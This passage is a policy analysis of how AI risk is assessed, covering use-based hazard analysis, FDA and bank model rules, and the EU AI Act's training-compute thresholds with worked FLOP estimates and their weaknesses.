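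If safety concerns a system's effects on its surroundings, an assessor has to know those surroundings, but developers of general models have not specified them. Khlaaf concludes that evaluating the models' risk and safety is "intractable due to the sheer number of applications". She argues that audits of general properties do not solve this because they ignore the conditions in which people will use the system. She compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying a "generic" vehicle.

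This is a strong argument against the bare claim "our model is safe", but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous. It also doesn't rule out narrower claims, such as that the model refused 98 of 100 requests for help with a given poison. A developer can support that claim without knowing anything about hiring or dermatology.

Khlaaf's remedy is to give AI systems an operational design domain of their own, with five categories:

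- the application, such as health or law;
- the people involved, from those who label the training data to those whom the output describes;
- the "vector", or the part of the system where the hazard arises, such as the training data or the interface;
- protected characteristics, such as race or disability;
- assets, such as data and money.

After picking an application, assessors go through the other categories together, looking for hazards in how the categories interact. They then rate each hazard, reduce it and rate it again. A model used in many fields needs a separate assessment for each intended use.

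Khlaaf's sample lists have 8 main kinds of people, 6 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets, which makes 6,384 combinations for one application. Her 17 sample fields bring the total to 108,528, and a field such as "law" is still broader than a single use. She wants assessors to consider every category even where they see no risk, although a team could presumably dismiss most combinations in seconds. The mole company could manage this. The provider of a general assistant could finish only by first deciding which uses to support, and it would then be assessing a set of narrower products.

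Khlaaf probably wouldn't see that as a defect, since she thinks it unproductive to insist on evaluating a general model for every conceivable task first. But she leaves the estimation of likelihood outside her paper, so the method identifies hazards but doesn't estimate how often they will cause harm. Defining a domain in writing also doesn't keep users within it. A self-driving car can check its location and the weather and hand back control, whereas a chatbot receives only text and often cannot tell whether the person typing is a novelist or a patient.

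### Hazards that do not depend on the use

A developer might argue that it does not need to list a model's uses. Chemical suppliers label a solvent flammable without knowing who will buy it, because flammability is a property of the solvent. A model might likewise have hazards of its own, such as stating falsehoods, producing abuse or helping with weapons. Its developer could study these classes of hazard and leave others to assess specific uses.

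A developer can begin assessing some hazards without knowing which product the model will be used in. Reliable instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in a chatbot, a search tool or a tutoring app, so the developer can list mass death as a potential harm in each case. Its likelihood still depends on who has access and what else they would need.

Falsehoods are harder to analyse. Suppose a model misstates something important in one of every 200 summaries (an invented rate). Such an error matters little to someone choosing a film from summaries of reviews, but a law firm that summarises 10,000 contracts would get 50 misleading summaries, any of which might cost a client money. The developer has identified a hazard and measured how often it occurs, but can say almost nothing about the risk without knowing how the summaries will be used.

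Khlaaf makes a related complaint that catalogues of AI harms list what could go wrong without showing how a harm applies in a particular field or how probable it is. She also criticizes a framework for code-writing models that she had co-written the year before, because she now considers its "hazard sources" too general to yield a systematic search.

So the reply is partly right, because a developer can find and measure many hazards without listing uses, and it would be wasteful for every customer to repeat that work. But analysing classes of hazard supports only warnings about a model. It does not show that the model is safe for a particular use, just as a "flammable" label does not show that a solvent is safe in your kitchen.

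### IBM's questionnaires

In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM Research (2025) turn this division of hazards into a procedure. They start from the view that a model's use determines which risks matter. Hallucination (confident falsehood) is serious when a model summarises search results and perhaps irrelevant when it helps someone brainstorm a story. They also hold that some risks are present in every use of a model, so a company can examine the model once, reuse the results, and then assess only each new use and its context.

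One paper treats the broad field, the specific use, the context, the data, the model and the prompt as separate possible sources of risk. The team tried this out on five risks from an IBM catalogue, including hallucination, toxic output and personal information in data. Five AI risk researchers, one of them an author of the paper, wrote down fourteen conditions under which one of these risks might arise. The team then turned the conditions into questions for people at different stages of a project.

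The IBM team's example is a chatbot that answers tourists' questions at a visitor centre. The project owner first describes the problem, the expected users and the people the chatbot might affect. Because visitors will type their own questions and see the replies, the procedure flags prompt injection, in which someone writes an input to make the model misbehave. A data scientist then checks whether the model's developer screened the training data for toxic material. If the documentation doesn't cover this, the team would still flag toxic output, because there is no evidence that the risk is absent. The last question is whether the model's licence permits this use.

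The result is a list of "potential risks" for people to review. Piorkowski and colleagues leave the likelihood and priority of each risk to that review, and they exclude wider effects, such as those on jobs and the environment. The visitor centre is an illustration, not a trial with a working project team.

Treating missing documentation as a warning is sensible, because customers usually buy these models without seeing how the developer made them. But the procedure's first step requires someone to describe the problem that the AI will solve. The visitor centre can do this in a sentence, whereas a company that buys a general assistant for all its staff is again left with "any task at work" as its description.

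### What NIST and Berkeley ask developers to map

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework also depends on context. Of its four functions, "govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" identifies risks in context, "measure" assesses them, and "manage" decides what to do about them.

Under "map", NIST asks organisations to document a system's intended purposes, the settings in which they will deploy it, its types of users and their expectations, and the laws and norms that apply there. It also asks them to categorise the system, examine its capabilities, costs and benefits, look for risks in components from other companies, and record the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. NIST suggests basing these estimates on expected use, past uses of AI in similar contexts, public incident reports and comments from outsiders.

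The mole company could answer all of this in one afternoon, except for the likelihoods. For the developer of a general model, the settings span most of the economy, and there may be no past uses of a new ability to consult.

The University of California, Berkeley profile by Barrett and colleagues keeps NIST's structure and adds instructions for developers of large general-purpose models. Its examples of foreseeable misuse include disinformation and help with chemical or biological weapons. Developers also assess whether the model could lead to severe or catastrophic harm through factors such as a capacity to manipulate people, a loss of human control over the system, damage to democratic processes, or bias or errors that are correlated across many deployments.

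The last of these exposes a weakness in assessing one use at a time. Suppose an update causes a model used by 400 companies to misread dates in one format. A hospital finds a few wrong appointments and a bank finds a few late payments. Each customer's failure table gives the problem a modest rating. Only someone looking at the model as a whole would see that 400 organisations had failed on the same morning, and Khlaaf's separate assessments might never connect those failures.

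Barrett and colleagues also tell developers to keep tracking important risks that they cannot yet measure. A risk with no likelihood estimate then stays on the record as an open problem, whereas a team that counted only measured risks could drop it. This is a modest but useful improvement, though estimating the likelihood would still take a separate model of how an ability leads to harm, with a probability for each step. Developers also decide for themselves what they could reasonably have foreseen, and the profile is voluntary.

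### Medical advice from a chatbot

Under the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software counts as a medical device largely because of its intended use, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A company that sells clinics a program to help diagnose moles from photographs therefore comes under the oversight of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A patient can send the same photograph to a general chatbot and get a similar kind of answer. Yet the FDA does not appear to have ruled on whether a general chatbot is a device, and companies offer such chatbots to the public without clearance.

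Several exemptions also depend on purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the law exempts some software that advises health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. According to the National Law Review, the FDA relaxed its approach to this exemption in 2026 by removing most of the language that automatically brought software for urgent decisions under device rules. A chatbot that advises patients directly would not qualify, because patients are not health professionals. Mondaq reports that low-risk wellness products are also exempt if their makers do not claim that the products diagnose or treat disease.

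A company can thus stay outside the rules partly by being careful about what it says. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, objects to this in the case of ChatGPT Health, an OpenAI product that uses health records uploaded by its users. OpenAI's marketing says the product is not a diagnostic or symptom-screening tool. The Center argues that a manufacturer's claims about intended use are not enough to escape regulation, especially as OpenAI acknowledges that people routinely ask its original chatbot about their health. This is an argument about what the FDA should do, not an FDA decision. It is also hard to limit, because if frequent health questions made a chatbot a medical device, every popular chatbot would probably be one, including those whose makers never mention medicine. The EU's test of intended purpose has the same difficulty with hiring.

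The FDA is examining generative products more closely, but mainly those that already count as medical devices. It has noted that such a device may query models that are not medical devices, so a product can need clearance even when the model it queries does not. The agency published a discussion paper in August 2026 and stresses on its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy.

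Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes the paper's proposed grid for rating risk. One axis is what the AI function does, ranging from giving information without directing anyone, to directing an action, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. The other is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The law firm Covington (2026) finds it unclear how the grid relates to the existing Classes I to III for devices.

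The grid rates functions, which helps when a product does several things. Explaining what melanoma is and advising someone whether to see a doctor about a mole would get different positions. But someone must first list the functions, and open-ended input makes that difficult. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) includes uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use among the risks specific to generative devices.

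The FDA's approach to testing draws loosely on how doctors are trained and evaluated. A device would first undergo standard tests outside the clinic, and its maker would then confirm the results in clinical conditions, for instance on real patients' past questions. According to Lenz, the FDA would judge the finished product by its intended use. She objects that the paper doesn't discuss how a manufacturer should set the design requirements that would determine the product's pass mark. This omission is serious because the manufacturer of an open-ended product would have to decide what the product should do before choosing the test questions, whereas a medical student's examiners already know roughly what a doctor does.

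One product that received clearance avoids most of this by being narrow. McGuireWoods reports that UpDoc, a clinical AI company, announced in June 2026 what it called the first clearance for device software with a language model that talks to patients. The vendor IntuitionLabs describes it as a prescription-only tool that records blood sugar, meals and symptoms in conversation and carries out insulin instructions set entirely by a physician. Patients can phrase things as they like, but the model does not choose the dose. MedTech Dive, however, reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. These accounts conflict unless MedTech Dive does not count UpDoc's pilot projects as being on the market.

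### Models in banks

American banks have used statistical models for decades to score borrowers and forecast losses, and their regulators also begin with a model's purpose. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other agencies in April 2026, recommends clearly stating that purpose at the start of development to guide the choice of data and tests. A model's importance depends on its purpose and on how much of the bank's business it affects. Even an accurate model can be high-risk if staff misapply it, and a bank that extends a model to a new use should consider analysing that use separately.

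The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from this guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They do not cite the lack of a single purpose, so the exclusion isn't evidence that they share Khlaaf's view. The exclusion is odd, though, because the rules otherwise follow purpose. The guidance covers a bank that scores loan applicants with an older kind of machine learning, but not one that uses a large language model to score the same applicants for the same purpose.

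The boundary matters less in practice than it may seem to, because the guidance is not enforceable, mainly concerns banks with over $30 billion in assets, and the agencies still expect banks to determine suitable controls for excluded tools through their own risk management. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew the 2011 guidance and announced plans for a request for information on how banks use AI. A criticism in American Banker was that this left bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI themselves.

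On 4 November 2026, the OCC addressed part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The title is the current administration's term for artificial intelligence. Examiners are to focus less on a system's technical sophistication than on the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given the system, and how closely people supervise it. The OCC notes that a simple rule-based agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting.

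*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains how a bank might apply this. Before deployment, the bank may write down what the system is and is not for, who can start it, which data it can reach and what actions it can take. It may then assess each use separately. These steps are optional because the framework creates no requirements for banks.

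This looks much like an operational design domain, except that the bank writes it rather than the model's developer. It also limits what the assistant can access, which a list of purposes does not. A bank that gives every employee a general assistant cannot predict their questions, but it can keep the assistant away from the payment system and customers' account records. Those restrictions remove some of the worst rows from the failure table, whatever employees type. Bad advice to a loan officer stays in the table, because the assistant needs no special access to give it.

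## Training compute as a trigger for closer assessment

Hazard analysis takes expert time, and regulators cannot study every general-purpose model. The lists in Annex III of the AI Act sort systems by use, so they do not help regulators choose among models. To select models for closer assessment, the Act relies mainly on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Each is roughly one addition or multiplication, and the largest training runs now use nearly 10²⁷.

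A compute threshold selects models for closer assessment, but does not identify a hazard or estimate its probability. Training compute does not in itself make a model unsafe. It is a useful trigger because it can be measured quickly and because a flaw in a model trained with more compute can do more harm. The threshold works if the models above it are usually the ones worth assessing, and fails if dangerous models start to appear below it.

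### Why compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) defends the choice of compute. Outside experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

The main argument for using compute as a trigger is that it tracks capability. Pre-training teaches a language model to predict the next piece of text, and its errors shrink predictably as developers use more compute, a pattern researchers describe with "scaling laws". Among the 231 language models in the study, larger training runs produced lower prediction error. Compute is less closely linked to practical ability. Erben and colleagues report that it helps predict average performance across many tasks but is not a reliable guide to any single task. This limits its value for risk assessment, because some of the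 worst harms depend on single abilities, such as helping someone grow a dangerous virus.

A company can also estimate training compute before the model exists, because it reserves its chips before training begins, whereas tests of the model's abilities have to wait. Outsiders can in principle check the figure, because a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long without seeing the customer's code or data. Since compute is expensive, a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford lawyers and safety teams, not university laboratories.

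Training compute is harder for outsiders to check in practice. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of the notable models in the main public database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. The Commission can demand the figure from a provider, but it may struggle to verify it. Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act gives authorities access to cloud companies' records. They suggest protecting whistleblowers and investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute.

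### Two ways to estimate it

For most large language models, a short formula gives a good approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

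Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about a sixth as much:

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The formula needs an adjustment for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Erben and colleagues count only the active ones. A model that uses 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time therefore needs about as much training compute per token as an ordinary 40-billion-parameter model.

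The other method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Training usually achieves between 20% and 60% of the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Assuming 40%, the cluster would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues say is usual for leading models, so an inspector would have no reason to doubt the declared figure.

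Across 23 models, the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues would require providers to report both estimates and would use their geometric mean (the square root of their product). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are more lenient, letting a provider choose its method as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%.

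### Lines at 10²³, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

The Act and its guidelines use two training-compute thresholds, and American rules have used a third, higher one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the largest training-compute estimate in Our World in Data, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Against 10²³ | Against 10²⁵ | Against 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63 times the line | 63% of the line | 6% of the line |
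| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380 times | 3.8 times | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra (estimate) | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 9,400 times | 94 times | 9.4 times |

The 10²³ threshold helps determine whether a model counts as a GPAI model. It comes from the guidelines, not the Act, and applies to models that generate text or speech, or that generate images or video from text. The European Commission chose it as the typical compute for training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. Its examples show why it did not rely on parameter count alone. A model with 600 million parameters exceeded the threshold, at 1.3 × 10²³, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, while one with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens stayed below it, at 7.5 × 10²².

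The first threshold, 10²³ FLOP, is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training used 10²⁴ FLOP, and in exceptional cases a model below the threshold can qualify if it handles a wide range of tasks. Providers of GPAI models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Stack reported in July 2025 that Epoch AI, a research group that runs the main public database of AI models, had found at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be.

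The EU AI Act presumes that a GPAI model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The American threshold of 10²⁶ began as a reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been revoked. The Biden administration used the same number in export rules in January 2025, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses it. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the European threshold but not the American one.

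### After a model crosses 10²⁵

A model that crosses the training compute threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which would place it among the most advanced models. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, and providers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

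Suppose a company decides in December 2026 to train a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the compute threshold. Because companies plan their chip use in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate a model's training compute before the main pre-training run starts. In the notification, the company gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how it calculated the figure. A company that expects to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use, in case later training takes the model over it.

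The company may argue in its notification that the presumption is wrong. It could point out that GPT-6 Astra used more than 20 times as much compute, and include benchmark forecasts that put its own model well behind the leading ones. The burden of proof is on the company, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It cannot rely on safety filters, because the Commission treats those as ways of managing a systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. The company's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments and end if it accepts them, but the company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

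Under the guidelines, high-impact capabilities are not a fixed level, because the most advanced models keep improving. The 10²⁵ compute threshold, however, stays fixed until someone changes it. As the most advanced models move further above it, more models will exceed it without being close to the most advanced, and the Act's procedure for treating a model as an exception will have to handle ordinary cases. The threshold can also miss models that should be covered, but the Commission can designate a model below it if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

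### What "cumulative" compute includes

The Act counts the cumulative compute used in training. Under recital 111, this includes compute used for activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. That leaves a lot to interpret, since a company building one model may also train several others, run hundreds of experiments and generate text that it later discards.

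The European Commission asks providers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, particularly any that directly updated its parameters. If a company starts from existing weights or merges several models, the compute used to produce those weights counts too. A separate test, based on a third of the original model's compute, applies to companies that modify somebody else's model. Compute used to generate private synthetic data also counts, even if the data is later discarded. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 counts the compute for all 100, because it could not have picked the 10 without generating the rest.

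Compute spent on failed experiments does not count if nothing is reused except what the staff learned. Compute spent on safety testing is also excluded, as is compute spent training a reward model (a separate model that grades the main model's answers) or a "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate. Compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count either, since developers may be unable to tell that data from other public data.

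The guidelines have no separate rule for reinforcement learning. Their general rule covers the parameter updates, and the rule on private synthetic data seems to cover the answers that the model produces during training. Producing these answers can take far more compute than the updates. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and learning from it took about 10¹¹ FLOP, so counting only the updates would miss more than 99% of the compute.

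Here is how the rules would apply to the 70-billion-parameter model, with invented figures for everything after pre-training:

| Activity | FLOP | Counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Generating 3 trillion tokens of private synthetic data with a 405-billion-parameter model | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, including the model's answers | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
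| Abandoned experiments | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Training a reward model | 0.4 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Safety tests | 0.1 × 10²⁴ | No |

Generating text takes only about 2ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, because it doesn't update the parameters. The total that counts is 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, so a model that seemed comfortably below the 10²⁵ threshold after pre-training exceeds it.

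The model could also fall back below the threshold. If the company made its synthetic data public, a literal reading of the guidelines would let it leave out 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and report 7.8 × 10²⁴. The company might not even need this exclusion, because an honest estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ would be within the permitted 30% of the true figure. Erben and colleagues defend similar tolerances on the grounds that such imprecision matters less if the aim is to separate models that differ by a factor of ten. But a company close to the threshold has a reason to choose the lower estimate.

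Erben and colleagues would draw some of these boundaries differently. They would count a computation only if it updates the final model or produces something tied to the model's current state. This excludes generating most synthetic data, because another developer could reuse the data, although they acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation. They also warn that any definition gives developers an incentive to use training methods that satisfy its wording but avoid its purpose.

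### Reasoning training

When the EU drafted the Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, according to an essay that Epoch AI published with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. The essay argues that compute has since become a worse guide to capability.

Its main example compares two OpenAI models from 2024. GPT-4o was a conventional chatbot model, while o1 had further training in working through problems step by step and used more inference compute on each answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77% at its high setting. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, they scored 50% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks the additional training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of extra pre-training would have changed the scores very little. OpenAI has not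 published the compute figures or confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, so the comparison depends on informed guesses.

These models are now old, but the example still shows that a FLOP of one kind of training can improve a model far more than a FLOP of another. Epoch AI's database lists an estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, and an additional 10% would bring o1 to about 4.2 × 10²⁵, so both would be above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The threshold fails only when reasoning training makes a model well below it competitive with the leading models.

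The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, improved its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. When the essay appeared, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. Under the EU's rules, this compute counts toward the total, but every operation has the same weight.

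### Inference compute and tools

Developers can also improve results after training by having a model try a problem many times and pick the best answer, or work through a longer chain of reasoning. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers once might take only 10²⁴ in a model that makes up the difference with more compute at inference. On these illustrative figures, the second model would fall far below the EU's threshold.

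Ansari lists three other ways to get around a compute threshold, drawn from Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a model. The EU's cumulative count at least partly blocks these, because it includes the compute used to produce any reused weights. Neither the EU nor any other threshold regime Ansari examines has an equivalent rule for inference compute.

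Tools can also make a model more capable without increasing its training compute. Epoch AI cites Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude a much more capable programmer by connecting it to outside tools and databases. The company can add such tools long after it has reported the model's training compute. The provider of a systemic-risk model has to keep assessing it throughout its life, so the assessment can take new tools into account. The provider of a model below the compute threshold has no such duty, and a customer may supply the tools.

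A law could also set a trigger for inference. Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. This assessment assumes that the company cooperates and the user has limited skills. None of the twenty is adequate against a state that wants to evade them, and they are much less effective for models that people download and run on their own machines.

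Ansari goes further and calls it "empirically false at the frontier" that training compute determines capability. Ansari is right if "determines" means that nothing else matters, but the threshold only requires that the most capable models usually be among those trained with the most compute. The seven highest compute estimates in Our World in Data's December figures are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, which fits that pattern but isn't strong evidence for it, because so many leading models have no estimate.

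### Distillation and cheaper training

In distillation, a small "student" model is trained to imitate a large "teacher". DistilBERT, an early student, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI says leading companies increasingly sell distilled models because they are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for instance, trained the smaller Llama 4 models with help from a larger one called Behemoth.

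The EU's compute count for a student model leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a teacher and then trains a student with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training the student takes about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a quarter of the threshold, though the student may outperform older models well above it. If the company also sells the teacher in the EU, it must assess that model's systemic risks and may learn much of what it needs to know about the student. If it keeps the teacher in-house and releases only the student, the Commission would have to notice the student and designate it as a systemic-risk model.

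Including the teacher's compute would cause a different problem. Erben and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to calculate what share of a helper model's training contributed to the final model. Counting the teacher's full compute toward every student would put even a tiny, weak student above the threshold.

Algorithmic progress makes training compute a weaker proxy for ability even when companies use no second model, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model that improved from 45% to 68% on a school mathematics test after fine-tuning that used about 2% of its original training compute. Scoring around 80% on that test had previously required about 34 billion parameters. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than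 prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Price also reflects cheaper chips and competition, so this is only indirect evidence about training.

Regulators could respond to steady algorithmic progress by periodically lowering the compute threshold. Epoch AI doubts this would be enough, because the training process is changing and nobody understands well how its parts interact.

### The most advanced models or a fixed level of danger

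Whether these objections rule out a compute threshold depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues think it is a bad way to mark a fixed level of capability, since the compute needed to reach that level keeps falling. They would use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time. On this view, regulators should focus on models that can do something new. It doesn't matter that a developer can now reproduce an older leading model with a tenth of the compute, because regulators have already had a chance to study models that capable.

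A regulator that wants to cover every model with a certain ability has to lower the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient, while one that wants to cover only the leading models has to raise it as their training compute grows. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, because 10²⁵ would capture previous-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk. They also suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year, or automatically keeping it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. With GPT-6 Astra at 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the automatic threshold would now be 9.4 × 10²⁵, close to the 10²⁶ they recommended.

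The Act's wording supports them, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But a model that gives real help to someone making a biological weapon will give the same help two years later, when newer models have overtaken it and more people can afford to run it. Erben and colleagues answer that society may adapt, for instance by using newer AI for defence. This is plausible for software, where defenders can find the same flaws as attackers and fix them. It is less reassuring for pathogens, because vaccines and hospital beds take longer to produce than software updates.

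A short list is therefore more useful for finding new dangers than for controlling existing ones. Epoch AI takes a compatible view in its essay, arguing that compute can show which models deserve scrutiny, but evaluations must then establish what those models can do. A regulator would still need another way to decide when a model can safely leave the list.

### How many models cross the line

A fixed compute threshold captures more models each year because spending on training keeps growing. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated how many models such thresholds would capture. They took Epoch AI's data on notable models from 2017 to 2023 and projected total AI compute, with a central growth rate of 4.1 times a year. They then assumed that developers would use 40% of that compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years,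 and divided this training compute among large and small models in the same pattern as before.

| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵, total by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10²⁶, total by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, per year | 14 to 16 | 6 to 35 |

The count in the last row stays stable because the threshold rises with the training compute of the leading models. The count matches the list of 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues have in mind, although it covers new releases each year, not all models on the market.

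The forecast may overstate the number of models covered by EU law, because the Act does not cover models that companies offer only in other parts of the world, or understate it, because Epoch AI's database leaves out less prominent models and Kumar and Manning do not count modified versions. The definitions of compute also differ. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* page describes Epoch AI's figure as pre-training plus fine-tuning, while the EU also counts compute used to generate private synthetic data, so a model listed slightly below 10²⁵ in the database could exceed that threshold under EU law.

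Epoch AI counts 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure that is almost certainly too low for December 2026. Kumar and Manning already put the number at about 30 in April 2025, and in April 2026 Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. Companies have also stopped disclosing the details outsiders need to count them.

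The number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP has grown similarly. According to Epoch AI, the first was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, and the trend pointed to around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If that is roughly right, the higher threshold that Erben and colleagues recommended would already cover more models than they wanted. Raising the threshold once would solve the Commission's problem for a year or two.

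The Commission has limited capacity to assess models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff. That is about one person for each of the 33 disclosed models, and with 165 models it would be about one for every five. Providers do most of the assessment themselves, but the unit still has to read what they submit and decide which of their findings to question.

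### The EU's review of the threshold

The Commission can update the 10²⁵ threshold without new legislation. Article 51(3) of the Act, in the text on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act "when necessary" so that they reflect the state of the art.

The European Commission included a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for 2026 and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex and described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi reported that by April experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

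The Commission does not appear to have revised either the threshold or its July 2025 guidelines since then. In September 2026 Ansari still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force, and in late August the Commission's website still offered the 2025 guidelines. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) probably has the year wrong when it dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, since the document it describes has the same 10²³ criterion and the Commission's copy is dated 18 July 2025.

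Setting a threshold is difficult partly because companies want to know the rules before they commit to a training run. A new fixed threshold would be predictable but soon out of date. A threshold tied to the largest run would last longer, but a company could cross it or drop below it because of something a competitor did, and might not learn how much compute the competitor had used until after its own training had begun.

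## Capability, generality and reach as criteria for classification

A model can enter the AI Act's systemic-risk category without crossing a compute threshold, which may matter more as training becomes more efficient. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less. These models would probably fall below the 10²⁶ threshold that Erben and colleagues recommended, unless the EU's broader way of counting compute pushed them over it.

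### The two routes in Article 51

Article 51(1) of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. Under point (a), the model has high-impact capabilities, assessed with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. Training compute above 10²⁵ floating-point operations only creates a presumption that the model has these capabilities. Under point (b), the European Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

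Article 51 does not name any benchmark. The Commission may change the compute threshold and add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act. Until it adds benchmarks or indicators, a provider whose model was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP has no official test for point (a).

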